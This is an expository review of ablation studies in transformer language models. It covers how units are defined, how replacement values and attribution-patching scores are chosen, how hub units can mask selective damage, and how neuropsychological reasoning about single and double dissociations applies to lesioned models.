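# Ablation of hub and non-hub units in language models and the dissociations it can reveal

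## Units, ablation, hubs and dissociations

Ablation means disabling part of a trained neural network to see what the network can no longer do. Neuropsychologists reason the same way about people with brain injuries. If a person with damage to one brain region loses speech but can still do arithmetic, that region is probably needed for speech but not for arithmetic. Researchers now apply the method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next word of a text and acquire grammar, arithmetic and many other abilities in the process.

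Some units in a language model are hubs, meaning that they have unusually many connections or that many different tasks rely on them. Removing a hub may ruin every ability at once, while removing an ordinary unit may have no measurable effect. Neither result reveals much about how different abilities are divided among the units. This raises the question of whether damaging well-chosen groups of units can impair one ability and spare another when removing single units does not.

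### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. This list is the initial state of the token's residual stream, a running record that the model updates at each layer. Every layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads bring in information from other tokens. Each head computes a "query" for the current token, compares it with a "key" for each earlier token, and copies over a mixture of "values" from the tokens that match best. The MLP works on one token at a time. It computes thousands of intermediate numbers from the stream, passes them through a nonlinear function, and converts the result into an update. Each intermediate number is the output of one MLP neuron. Heads and MLPs add their results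 to the stream, and after the last layer the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare the stream to an addressable memory that attention heads read from and write to.

Here, a unit is any part of this machinery that a researcher can disable separately: an MLP neuron, an attention head, or one dimension of the residual stream (one position in the list of numbers). Papers use the words "unit" and "neuron" much less consistently. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) uses "unit" for a dimension of the residual stream at the output of a layer, as does *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) in its main experiments. *Probing Neural Topology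 of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls the same thing a "neuron". *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) use "neuron" to mean an MLP neuron. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also counts the individual numbers that make up the queries, keys and values of attention as neurons.

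The definition of a unit affects how many units a given percentage covers. Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters share one architecture, with 32 layers and 4,096 residual dimensions. AlKhamissi and colleagues count one unit per dimension in each layer, or 131,072 in all. The same architecture has 14,336 MLP neurons per layer, or about 459,000 in all. Onami and colleagues count 5,570 neurons in the top 0.5% of the Llama 3.1 version, which implies a total of about 1.1 million. The top 1% of the same network can therefore mean about 1,300, 4,600 or 11,000 units.

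The units also differ in kind. A residual dimension carries what all the earlier layers have added to it, so zeroing one affects many computations, whereas zeroing an MLP neuron removes a single contribution. Similar percentages in two studies may therefore not mean similar damage. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who argue that research on neural networks should borrow more from neuroscience, list finding a suitable unit of analysis among the field's basic difficulties.

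### Ablation

To ablate a unit, a researcher replaces its output while the model runs with zero, with its average over many texts, or with the value it took on some other input. The result depends on both the replacement value and the method of choosing units. The model's weights don't change, so the researcher can undo the ablation and repeat it exactly, which a neurologist can't do with brain damage. Some papers call ablations "lesions", a term from neuropsychology.

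Ablation is older than language models. Millière and Buckner recount that early connectionists, who modelled the mind with small neural networks, disabled nodes at random and found "graceful degradation", a gradual decline in performance as the damage grew. Researchers can learn about the network as a whole from random damage, but to learn what particular units do, they need targeted ablation, in which they choose units for a reason and compare the result with damage to another set.

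AlKhamissi and colleagues ran a typical ablation experiment. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences than to the non-words. Then they ablated the top 1% of these units and asked the model to continue the phrase "The quick brown fox". The intact models all continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". After the ablation, Mistral-7B mostly repeated the word "fool", and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct repeated the meaningless phrase "of An O". When they ablated the same number of randomly chosen units instead, both models finished the sentence correctly.

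The random set is a matched control, equal in size to the target set, so the amount of damage cannot explain a difference between their effects. The targeted units might still have mattered because they were more active or better connected than most, rather than because they process language. Stricter controls therefore also match the two sets on layer, activity or connectivity.

The garbled output is an example of collapse, in which the model can no longer write fluently or do any of its tasks. Collapse makes other results hard to interpret, because a model that can only write "fool" will fail any arithmetic test that requires a written answer, whether or not the ablation damaged its arithmetic.

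### Hubs

Researchers identify hubs either by their pattern of connections or by their importance to tasks. Zheng and colleagues use connections, treating each unit as a node in a graph. They link two units according to how closely their activity correlates as the model processes a text token by token, so a highly connected unit is one whose activity correlates strongly with that of many others.

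Onami and colleagues identify shared units by their importance across seven tasks, including legal questions, mathematics, medicine and translation. They gave every unit an attribution score on each task, which is a quick estimate of how much the output would change if the unit were removed. A unit counts as shared if it scores in the top 0.5% on all seven tasks. Shilov and colleagues use millions of ordinary text passages instead of preselected tasks. They call a neuron "always on" if it ranks among the most influential on more than 20% of all prompts, and they found 17 such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Task-specific units, by contrast, are influential for one task but not for the others tested.

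These definitions may not pick out the same units. Two units' activations can be correlated even if later layers use neither unit. *Behavioral Studies Using Large-Scale Brain Networks* distinguishes provincial hubs, which have most of their links inside their own module, from connector hubs, which have many links to other modules. A provincial hub could be very highly connected and still serve only one function.

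Whether a unit counts as shared depends on how many tasks researchers test. Kryvosheieva and colleagues listed the 1% of units most responsive to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. No unit appeared on all 67 lists, and the most general one, in a Gemma model, appeared on 52. Under the strict rule that a shared unit must appear on every list, these models have no shared units for grammar, but a unit that appears on 52 lists is clearly a hub.

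### Single and double dissociations

Neurologists have drawn inferences from selective damage since the nineteenth century. Paul Broca described patients who could understand language but could barely speak, and Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but incoherently and could not understand language. Post-mortem examinations showed that the two groups had damage in different parts of the brain. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" for this kind of pattern.

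In a single dissociation, damage impairs task A but spares task B. A standard example is aphasia from injuries confined to the brain's language areas. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite studies in which patients with such injuries had severe trouble with language but largely kept their arithmetic and general reasoning. A double dissociation also requires a second lesion that impairs task B but spares task A.

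The table gives invented accuracy scores for a model that gets 90% on both tasks when intact. Each row is one possible outcome of an experiment with two lesions.

| Outcome | Lesion 1, task A | Lesion 1, task B | Lesion 2, task A | Lesion 2, task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 90% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| Collapse | 2% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Single dissociation | 40% | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Double dissociation | 40% | 89% | 88% | 35% |

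A single dissociation may only mean that task A is harder than task B, in which case mild damage of almost any kind would affect A first. Difficulty alone cannot explain the double dissociation in the bottom row, because A would have to be harder than B under one lesion and easier under the other. Neuropsychologists therefore value double dissociations highly, although how much even these prove about separate mechanisms is still disputed.

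Han and colleagues report a result close to the bottom row of the invented table, in language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. When they lesioned the neurons most important for language tasks, the models made errors of syntax and word form but largely kept their ability to reason. When they lesioned the neurons most important for physical reasoning, the models wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. This description rests on the researchers' reading of sample outputs. Their accuracy figures show a similar pattern, but less cleanly than the table does. The physical-reasoning lesions cut accuracy by 16.0% on other physical-reasoning tasks and by 4.1% on tasks from other domains. In practice, an ability described as "spared" is usually still impaired, but much less than the others.

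### What hubs do to the picture

The idea that hubs should be treated separately comes from network science. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) studied networks in which the probability that a node has k links falls off as a power of k, P(k) ~ k^(−γ). Most nodes in such a "scale-free" network, such as the internet, have few links, and a few have very many. The network survives random failures, which mostly hit poorly connected nodes, but breaks apart when the few best-connected nodes are deliberately removed.

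The hub hypothesis extends this to brains and language models. In its simplest form, it predicts that damage to hubs impairs many abilities and that damage elsewhere impairs few. Some evidence from patients supports it. For example, *Neuropsychological evidence of multi-domain network hubs in the human thalamus* reports wider deficits after lesions to the stronger hubs of the thalamus.

The inference from scale-free networks to language models is weaker than it may appear. The result for scale-free networks concerns whether the network stays connected, not what it can do. A transformer with 1% of its units set to zero stays connected, because the rest of the residual stream still carries information from layer to layer. If damaging hubs has broad effects in a transformer, the likelier reason is that many later computations use the hubs' output.

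If the hypothesis is right, dissociations will be easy to miss, because a lesion that includes hubs will look like collapse even if most of its units serve a single task. When Onami and colleagues ablated the 5,529 units most influential for one task in Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell close to zero on nearly all seven tasks. Only 316 of those units were shared across all the tasks. When the researchers spared the shared units and ablated the rest, the damage fell mainly on the task used to select them, so fewer than 6% of the ablated units had hidden the selective effects. Some of the study's scores are odd. For example, ablating random units in another model, GPT-OSS-20B, raised its accuracy on one legal benchmark from 20% to 47%. The pattern across models is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

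Ablating a non-hub unit may show no effect. Shilov and colleagues found a group of six MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They measured damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities are unchanged and grows as they shift. To isolate the group, they first switched off the other MLP neurons in those six layers, apart from the always-on ones. With all six working, the divergence was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. A researcher testing these neurons one by one would have concluded that none of them mattered. Other groups are more fragile. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

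Millière and Buckner caution more generally that networks often spread a concept over many neurons and use the same neuron for several concepts, so the effects of damage need not correspond to any one function.

Removing one unit at a time is therefore likely to turn up a few units with large, general effects and many with none, which would suggest that the model contains nothing specialised. Ablating groups of units can correct that impression, but only if the groups are neither too small nor too large. Onami and colleagues found that ablating up to about 100 of a task's top-ranked units had little effect on its accuracy, which fell clearly between roughly 100 and 1,000 units. When they ablated the top 1% of all units, the model failed at nearly every task, probably because a set that large includes many units of general importance.

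## How units are removed and how their importance is scored

Researchers usually score every unit to choose which ones to ablate. The scoring method and the value that replaces each ablated unit's activation together affect how many hubs are ablated and how harmful their removal appears.

### Replacement values

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a unit's output into its average over a reference set of texts and its deviation from that average on the current text. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs about 10 on almost any text and 12 when the text contains a plural noun. Its average is a little over 10, and its deviation is never more than about 2.

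Zero ablation removes both parts. Researchers use it to find out what the model can still do when a unit contributes nothing, which makes it the closest equivalent of a brain lesion. But zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. During training the later layers adapted to a neuron that outputs about 10, so an output of 0 may put them in a state they have never been in. Han and colleagues avoid zero in their main experiments because an abnormal value may lower accuracy regardless of what the neuron does.

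Mean ablation removes only a unit's deviation from its mean, so it measures how much the model depends on changes in the unit's output from one text to another. If a hub's output barely changes, mean ablation will have little effect on the model, even if later layers can't work without the constant part. The mean can also be a value the unit never produces. For example, a neuron that outputs either −5 or 5 has a mean of 0. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) shows a two-peaked neuron of this kind in the language model RoBERTa, although most of the neurons in the study centre on zero.

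Resample ablation gives a unit the value it had on another, randomly chosen text. This tests whether the model needs the unit's information about the current text. Each unit can really produce the value it is given, but the combination of values across units may be impossible. For example, if the model is answering a legal question, the ablated units may carry information about a recipe while the rest carry information about the law.

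Counterfactual ablation replaces a neuron's output with its value on a prompt that differs in one relevant detail. For the subtraction "132 - 129 =", Han and colleagues use the alternative "130 - 129 =". The replacement shows whether the neuron carries information that distinguishes 132 from 130. Because the prompts are otherwise identical, the new value conflicts less with the rest of the network, though the model may still receive signs of both numbers at once. A model that answers "1" after this ablation may have subtracted correctly, but from 130 instead of 132.

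Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out two further limits of the counterfactual method. It requires matched prompts, which are difficult to construct for broad abilities, and the replacement value still contains information about the original prompt because the matched prompt shares most of its words.

Li and Janson divide the harm from any ablation into deletion, the loss of the unit's information about the current text, and spoofing, the insertion of false or contradictory information by the replacement value. To reduce spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces a unit's output with the constant that harms the model least on the task. They tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, the optimal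 constant caused 11% of the harm caused by zero, 33% of that caused by the mean and 18% of that caused by resampled values. All four methods delete all of the component's information about the current sentence, so the extra harm from the other three must come from spoofing.

This is a strong argument against reading the size of a zero-ablation effect as the importance of a unit. But optimal ablation is less convenient for studying dissociations because the best constant depends on the task, so researchers comparing two tasks would be using a slightly different lesion for each.

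### How much the replacement value matters

Pochinkov and colleagues ran an early systematic comparison of ablation methods. They removed randomly chosen neurons inside the attention heads of four models, 10% at a time, and also tried "peak ablation", which sets each neuron to its most common value. With half of these neurons removed, the next-token accuracy of Mistral 7B fell from 60% to 51% with peak values, 50% with means and 48% with zeros. Replacing the neurons' values with ones from random or machine-generated text cut it to between 18% and 27%. In RoBERTa with 90% of the neurons removed, however, zero ablation did less damage than peak ablation.

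These results are mainly of historical interest here because the units were chosen at random. Most random units have outputs centred near zero, so zero, the mean and the peak value are nearly the same. They would differ for a hub with a large constant output.

Later studies compare zero and mean ablation on deliberately chosen units, and the two methods usually give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, and accuracy on plain arithmetic fell by 60.2 and 55.4 points respectively. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

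Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the damage from zero ablation and mean ablation correlated at 0.99 or higher in five model families, but only at 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. By their description, they computed one mean over all units and layers rather than one for each unit. In the five families, the absolute value of this mean was between about 0.00001 and 0.0001, so mean ablation was in effect zero ablation, and the near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The correlation was lowest in GPT-2, where mean activations often differ clearly from zero.

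*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) zeroes a model's weights rather than its activations. Replacing the weights with their overall mean gave almost the same result, but that mean was tiny compared with the weights it replaced, so the similarity is weak evidence that the choice of replacement value doesn't matter. Using the means of single rows or columns of the weight matrices made the model's writing more variable.

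Researchers also disagree about whether zero or mean ablation disrupts a model less. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes zero ablation of attention heads as harsher than mean ablation. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studies models trained to rate chatbot answers, instead reports that mean ablation gave more variable results, so it used zero ablation. No single value seems safest for every model, and a result that holds under several values is much more convincing than a result from just one.

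### Why researchers estimate importance

The most direct way to find important units is to ablate each one and measure the result, but this requires a separate run of the model for every unit on every prompt. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, so testing every neuron on their 1,000 prompts per task would take 229 to 350 million runs for a single task. The number rises if researchers treat a neuron's output at each token as a separate unit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion such units on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

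Testing every group of units takes far more ablations than testing each unit alone. In discussing what a complete causal account would require, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution* that a set of n units has 2^n subsets. Six neurons have 64 subsets, and forty have about a trillion.

Researchers estimate the effect of every ablation at once, then actually ablate only the units with the highest estimates. Kramár and colleagues recommend working down the ranked list and testing each unit directly. This removes false positives but can't recover an important unit wrongly ranked far down the list.

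### The first-order scores

The estimates come from a standard approximation in calculus. Let *M* be a measure of the model's output, such as the probability of the correct answer. Hold the prompt and the rest of the computation fixed, and treat *M* as a function of one unit's activation, *a*. Ablation replaces *a* with a reference value *r*, so the true loss is *M*(*a*) − *M*(*r*). If *M* were a straight line between the two values, the loss would be the distance multiplied by the slope:

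*M*(*a*) − *M*(*r*) ≈ (*a* − *r*) × *M*′(*a*)

The slope *M*′(*a*) is the gradient, which shows how much the output would change if the activation changed slightly. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how to adjust a model's weights, gives the gradient for every unit.

The reference value *r* determines which type of ablation the score estimates. When *r* = 0, the formula becomes activation times gradient, which estimates the harm from zero ablation. Onami and colleagues use this version, as do Shilov and colleagues. When *r* is the unit's activation on an alternative prompt, the formula becomes activation difference times gradient, which estimates the harm from counterfactual ablation. This is attribution patching, the method Han and colleagues use. Kramár and colleagues calculate that it needs two forward passes and one backward pass to score every unit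 on a pair of prompts.

Han and colleagues illustrate the two factors with subject–verb agreement. A model should predict "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting the verb, so they have a large activation difference but a small gradient. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the two phrases and the model's choice of verb depends on that activation.

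Shilov and colleagues found that both factors in the zero-reference score, activation and gradient, contribute. They scored neurons in several ways, grouped those that often ranked highly together, and counted the prompts on which each group passed their ablation tests. Groups based on activation times gradient passed on 9.94% of prompts, compared with 6.31% for gradient alone and 2.72% for activation alone. Groups with randomly shuffled members passed on 2.91%, so activation alone did no better than chance.

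Papers also differ in how they combine scores across prompts. Onami and colleagues average the signed scores, so a unit that helps on half the prompts and harms on the other half may score close to zero. Shilov and colleagues take the absolute value on each prompt, so a neuron that consistently lowers the probability of the model's prediction counts as influential. Han and colleagues add up the signed scores and keep only neurons with positive totals. Two studies that use the same formula can therefore classify rather different sets of units as important.

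### When the estimate fails

Attribution patching uses a linear approximation, which is poor when the output depends on a unit in a strongly nonlinear way. Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which the method misses important units.

One source of error in the linear estimate is saturation. As a token's match score rises, the share of attention that a head gives it follows an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends. Suppose a token's match score is 10, which gives it 99.995% of the attention, and its score on the alternative prompt is −10, which gives it almost none. Because the curve is so flat at 10, the linear estimate of the change is less than 0.1 percentage points, while the real change is almost 100. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network.

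The other is cancellation, in which a unit makes the correct answer more likely directly but less likely through its effect on later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. A 5% error in the indirect effect could change it to −0.9975, and the estimated total would then be 0.0025, one twentieth of the true value. To catch such units, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, which disrupts the cancellation.

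Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors across five model families. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. For attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 20% on sentences like the one about Mary and John and 53% on factual recall. In GPT-2, one head ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect.

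The leading part of the error is half the squared distance between *a* and *r*, multiplied by the curvature of *M*. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature comes mainly from the response of later layers, not from the component itself. Adding the missing term in five small steps cut the error in Llama-3.1-8B to 3.5% on the Mary-and-John sentences, but only to 49% on factual recall. For MLP neurons measured after their nonlinear function, as in Shilov et al. and Han et al., the correction reduced errors by only 2–7%. Zhang and Wang plausibly attribute this to the nearly linear effect of such neurons, but a small improvement doesn't by itself show that the original error was small.

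Integrated gradients, an older remedy, averages the gradient at several points between the reference and the actual activation. Zhang and Wang estimate that applying it separately to each head of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

Better approximations haven't produced agreement on which units matter. Li and Subramani compared a version of integrated gradients that handles all components together with relevance patching, which uses modified rules for the backward pass. They measured overlap as the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For the same task, the two methods' lists of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of only 0.23, while the integrated-gradients lists for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. For single neurons, the two methods' overlap on the same task was 0.16. Which units are listed as most important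 for a task therefore depends partly on the scoring method, which makes the ablation that follows especially important.

### How the reference value can filter out hubs

The choice of reference affects hubs in a way that follows from the formulas alone. In an invented example, unit A has an activation of 10 on both the original and the alternative prompt, and a gradient of 0.3. Unit B has an activation of 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative, and a gradient of 0.5.

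| Unit | Original | Alternative | Gradient | Score with zero reference | Score with alternative reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | (10 − 10) × 0.3 = 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1 |

If a unit is equally active on every prompt and the model always depends on it, it will rank highly for task after task when its importance is scored against a reference activation of zero. When the reference is its activation on an alternative prompt, as in attribution patching, it will score zero on every task because the two activations are the same. Attribution patching can therefore exclude constantly active hubs from the set of units chosen for ablation.

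The score of 3 is also the less reliable of the two zero-reference scores, because zero is so far from A's normal activation. Suppose each unit's gradient rises by 0.04 for every increase of 1 in its activation. The true loss from zeroing A would then be 3 − ½ × 0.04 × 10² = 1, and from zeroing B it would be 1 − ½ × 0.04 × 2² = 0.92, so the apparent threefold difference would nearly vanish.

The filter removes only what stays constant between the prompts, so a hub whose activity changes can still score highly. Even if a neuron is always on, its output can still vary. The filter may also remove units that the task needs. A neuron that responds to a minus sign would have the same activation on "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =", so it would score zero for subtraction even if the model couldn't subtract without it.

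Comparisons between studies are consistent with this reasoning but don't establish it. Onami and colleagues used a zero reference and found that all seven tasks shared 2,055 of their top 5,570 units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which implies an overlap of at least 23% between any two tasks. Han and colleagues used an alternative-prompt reference and found an average overlap of 3% between tasks from different domains. But the two studies also differed in their models, tasks, types of unit and cutoffs. Onami and colleagues also found no shared units in GPT-OSS-20B, so a zero reference doesn't guarantee that hubs will dominate.

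Shilov and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by replacing each activation in their score with its standardised value, which measures distance from the neuron's average instead of from zero. The share of prompts explained fell slightly, from 9.94% to 9.04%. However, they set aside the same always-on neurons in every version, so the comparison can't establish whether measuring from the average would have filtered them out. A direct test would score the same units on the same prompts both ways and count how many shared units disappear.

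### Selecting with one value and removing with another

The value used to select units can differ from the value used to remove them. Onami and colleagues use zero for both, as do Shilov and colleagues. Li and Subramani select units by comparison with an altered prompt but then set them to zero. If a unit has an activation of 12 on the original prompt and 10 on the altered one, with a gradient of 0.3, its attribution-patching score is 0.6. Zeroing it would lower the output metric by an estimated 3.6, mostly because this also removes the activation of 10 common to both prompts, which played no role in its selection. Selecting units with a zero reference and then replacing their outputs with the values from the altered prompt can hide an effect. Unit A would be selected this way, but the replacement would change nothing.

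*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* uses zero ablation as a secondary check because its scoring method measures activity relative to a mean. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers kept only the heads that had scored close to zero and zeroed the others. The model retained about 70% of its accuracy, yet zeroing the low-scoring heads instead reduced its accuracy by less than 6%. The researchers suggest that such results can reflect redundancy, or the removal of other heads that were interfering.

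Han and colleagues tested the removal value separately. In Qwen2.5-32B, they selected neurons by attribution patching and removed the same neurons in three ways. Each cell below gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the removed neurons | Alternative-prompt value | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
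| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods caused selective damage, but using means or zeros caused much less than using values from an alternative prompt. Han and colleagues expected this because alternative-prompt values push the model towards the wrong answer. The largest figures therefore don't measure how much ability the model lost.

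The zero-ablation column also addresses a more serious worry about the counterfactual method, which is that the method itself could produce some of the apparent sparing. When Han and colleagues ablated one task's neurons and tested another task, they took the replacement values from the second task's alternative prompts. A neuron involved in verb agreement probably has almost the same activation on "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =", so swapping the two values would leave arithmetic unharmed even if arithmetic depended on that neuron. Zero ablation avoids this problem because it removes the neuron's whole output on every task, and zeroing the language neurons still lowered performance in the other domains by only 0.7 points.

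## When selective damage counts as a dissociation

A single dissociation may reflect only a difference in difficulty between two tasks. In 1930, the psychologist Karl Lashley reported that rats missing more than 15% of the cortex, from any part, had serious trouble with a complex maze, but losses of up to 50% didn't affect their performance on a simpler one. A rat missing 30% would show a single dissociation between the mazes, even though no part of the cortex served complex mazes alone.

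Damage can impair a hard task and spare an easy one even when both depend on the same system. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice calls this a "resource artefact" in his 1988 book, which Davies discusses in *Double Dissociation* (2010). A resource is any quantity that damage reduces and whose loss never improves performance. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, probably because rare words are harder and not because the brain has a separate system for them. The same could happen in a language model if ablating almost any units adds small errors to the residual stream. Errors much too small to change the model's answer to 2 + 2 might still change its answer to a three-digit multiplication.

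A single dissociation can still be strong evidence against a particular theory. In the 1960s, the dominant theory of memory was that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. This fitted a patient called HM, who after brain surgery could repeat six digits but couldn't form new long-term memories. It didn't fit another patient, KF, who had normal long-term learning but, given two digits, could recall only the first. Shallice recalled telling the colleague who first suggested this pattern that it was "theoretically impossible". Chater also points out that patients who can read whole words but not invented ones are a problem for some neural network models of reading. But unless the observed pattern contradicts a theory, a single dissociation can't rule out the possibility that the tasks merely differ in difficulty.

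### The one-resource argument

Two opposite deficits can rule it out. Let *r* be the amount of a resource that survives a lesion, and let *A*(*r*) and *B*(*r*) be the accuracy on tasks A and B. The two curves can have any shape, as long as neither ever falls as *r* grows. Lesion 1 leaves an amount *r*₁ and lesion 2 leaves *r*₂. Suppose that lesion 1 leaves accuracy on A lower, and accuracy on B higher, than lesion 2 does:

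*A*(*r*₁) < *A*(*r*₂) and *B*(*r*₁) > *B*(*r*₂)

If *r*₁ were at least *r*₂, accuracy on A would be at least as high after lesion 1 as after lesion 2, so the first inequality requires *r*₁ < *r*₂. By the same reasoning, the second requires *r*₁ > *r*₂. Both can't be true, so no single resource can produce this pattern, however much the tasks differ in difficulty.

To show a dissociation, researchers need to compare the two lesions on the same task. Comparing the two tasks after the same lesion isn't enough, as Shallice showed with a case like the following invented example. Accuracy on task A changes little under moderate damage and drops sharply under heavier damage, while accuracy on task B declines steadily.

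| Resource left | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 70% | 85% | 63% |
| 30% | 10% | 27% |

A double dissociation requires one lesion to harm task A more than a second lesion does, and the second to harm task B more than the first does. If a severe lesion damages both tasks more than a moderate one, the two lesions don't show a double dissociation, even if the model is better at A than at B after the moderate lesion and better at B than at A after the severe one.

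A crossover remains under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, because the proof uses only that order. Claims about the size of a deficit are less secure. Falls from 90% to 80% and from 30% to 20% are both ten points, but they may not reflect the same amount of damage.

The proof also assumes that losing the resource never improves performance. In language models, ablation sometimes does. Onami and colleagues raised one model's score on a legal benchmark by removing random units. Suppose an ablation makes a model less likely to write out its reasoning. Its mathematics might get worse while its score improves on a test that accepts only one-word answers. A change in the tendency to reason at length would then have moved the two scores in opposite directions by itself.

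In 1988, the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner described a stricter pattern called a reversed association, which Kadlec and van Rooij describe as sufficient to infer at least two underlying processes. It needs at least three conditions. Suppose the scores on tasks A and B are 40% and 89% after lesion 1, 88% and 35% after lesion 2, and 20% and 20% after lesion 3. Both scores rise from lesion 3 to lesion 1, but from lesion 1 to lesion 2, A rises and B falls. A single quantity that always helps both tasks can't explain the second change, and one that always helps one task and harms the other can't explain the first. The intact model can serve as the third condition if one of the lesions clearly lowers both scores.

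### What a double dissociation leaves open

Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation", wrote that "conclusive proof" of a specialised brain area required one. The one-resource argument shows only that a single quantity can't explain the results, and Davies describes several explanations that don't involve two separate systems.

The two tasks may share most of their components but each have a few of their own. Or they may share all of them but depend on each to different degrees. For example, if both tasks use components M1 and M2, partial damage to M1 might lower performance on task A from 90% to 40% and on task B only to 85%, while damage to M2 did the reverse. There may also be no distinct components. Shallice gives the example of two patients with blind spots, one at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and the other at 15. Each sees normally where the other is blind, but the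 cells responsible belong to one continuous map of the visual field.

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, reported a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in a simulated reading network whose parts all served both. The network, which Plaut had developed with Shallice, learned to convert the spellings of 40 words into meanings and then into pronunciations. Meanings were patterns over 98 features, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. "Clean-up" units corrected imperfect meanings. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains that concrete words made more use of this correction, while abstract words depended more on the direct connections from the spelling. Removing some of the direct connections therefore mainly impaired abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete ones.

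Two real patients show the same contrast. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and the other read 13% and 67%. This is a true crossover. In Plaut's network, it would have been wrong to infer separate systems for abstract and concrete words from such a pattern, though that would be a natural inference about the patients' brains.

Bullinaria replies that the two damaged sites did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call a module. This seems right, because the double dissociation in Plaut's network did reveal a real division of labour, though it was between reading a meaning from the spelling and correcting that meaning afterwards. Similarly, a double dissociation in a language model can show that two groups of neurons do different work without justifying names such as "grammar neurons" and "reasoning neurons".

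### Small networks and chance

In Plaut's simulation, the two lesions were in different places. A more radical possibility is that opposite deficits come from damage to a single, fully distributed network, in which every unit contributes a little to every answer. Bullinaria and Nick Chater tested this in 1995 with networks that learned regular items, which follow a common rule, and irregular items, which do not. Regular items reinforce one another during training, so the network learns them sooner and its outputs for them end up further from the threshold at which an answer counts as wrong. Damage moves the outputs back towards the threshold, and the irregular items usually cross it first. In large networks, Bullinaria and Chater found only this single dissociation.

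Small networks also produced the opposite dissociation, because removing one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) could change an answer. Bullinaria illustrates this by dividing each unit's contribution to an output by the sum of all contributions. Many single contributions were larger than the sum in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in a network with 100. A single contribution can exceed the sum because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. Bullinaria concludes that a simulation may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before such accidental dissociations disappear.

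Although language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, a large model may be as erratic under damage as a small one when only a few neurons contribute to a particular answer. In the group of copying neurons that Shilov and colleagues isolated in Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single neuron was enough to disrupt the model's predictions.

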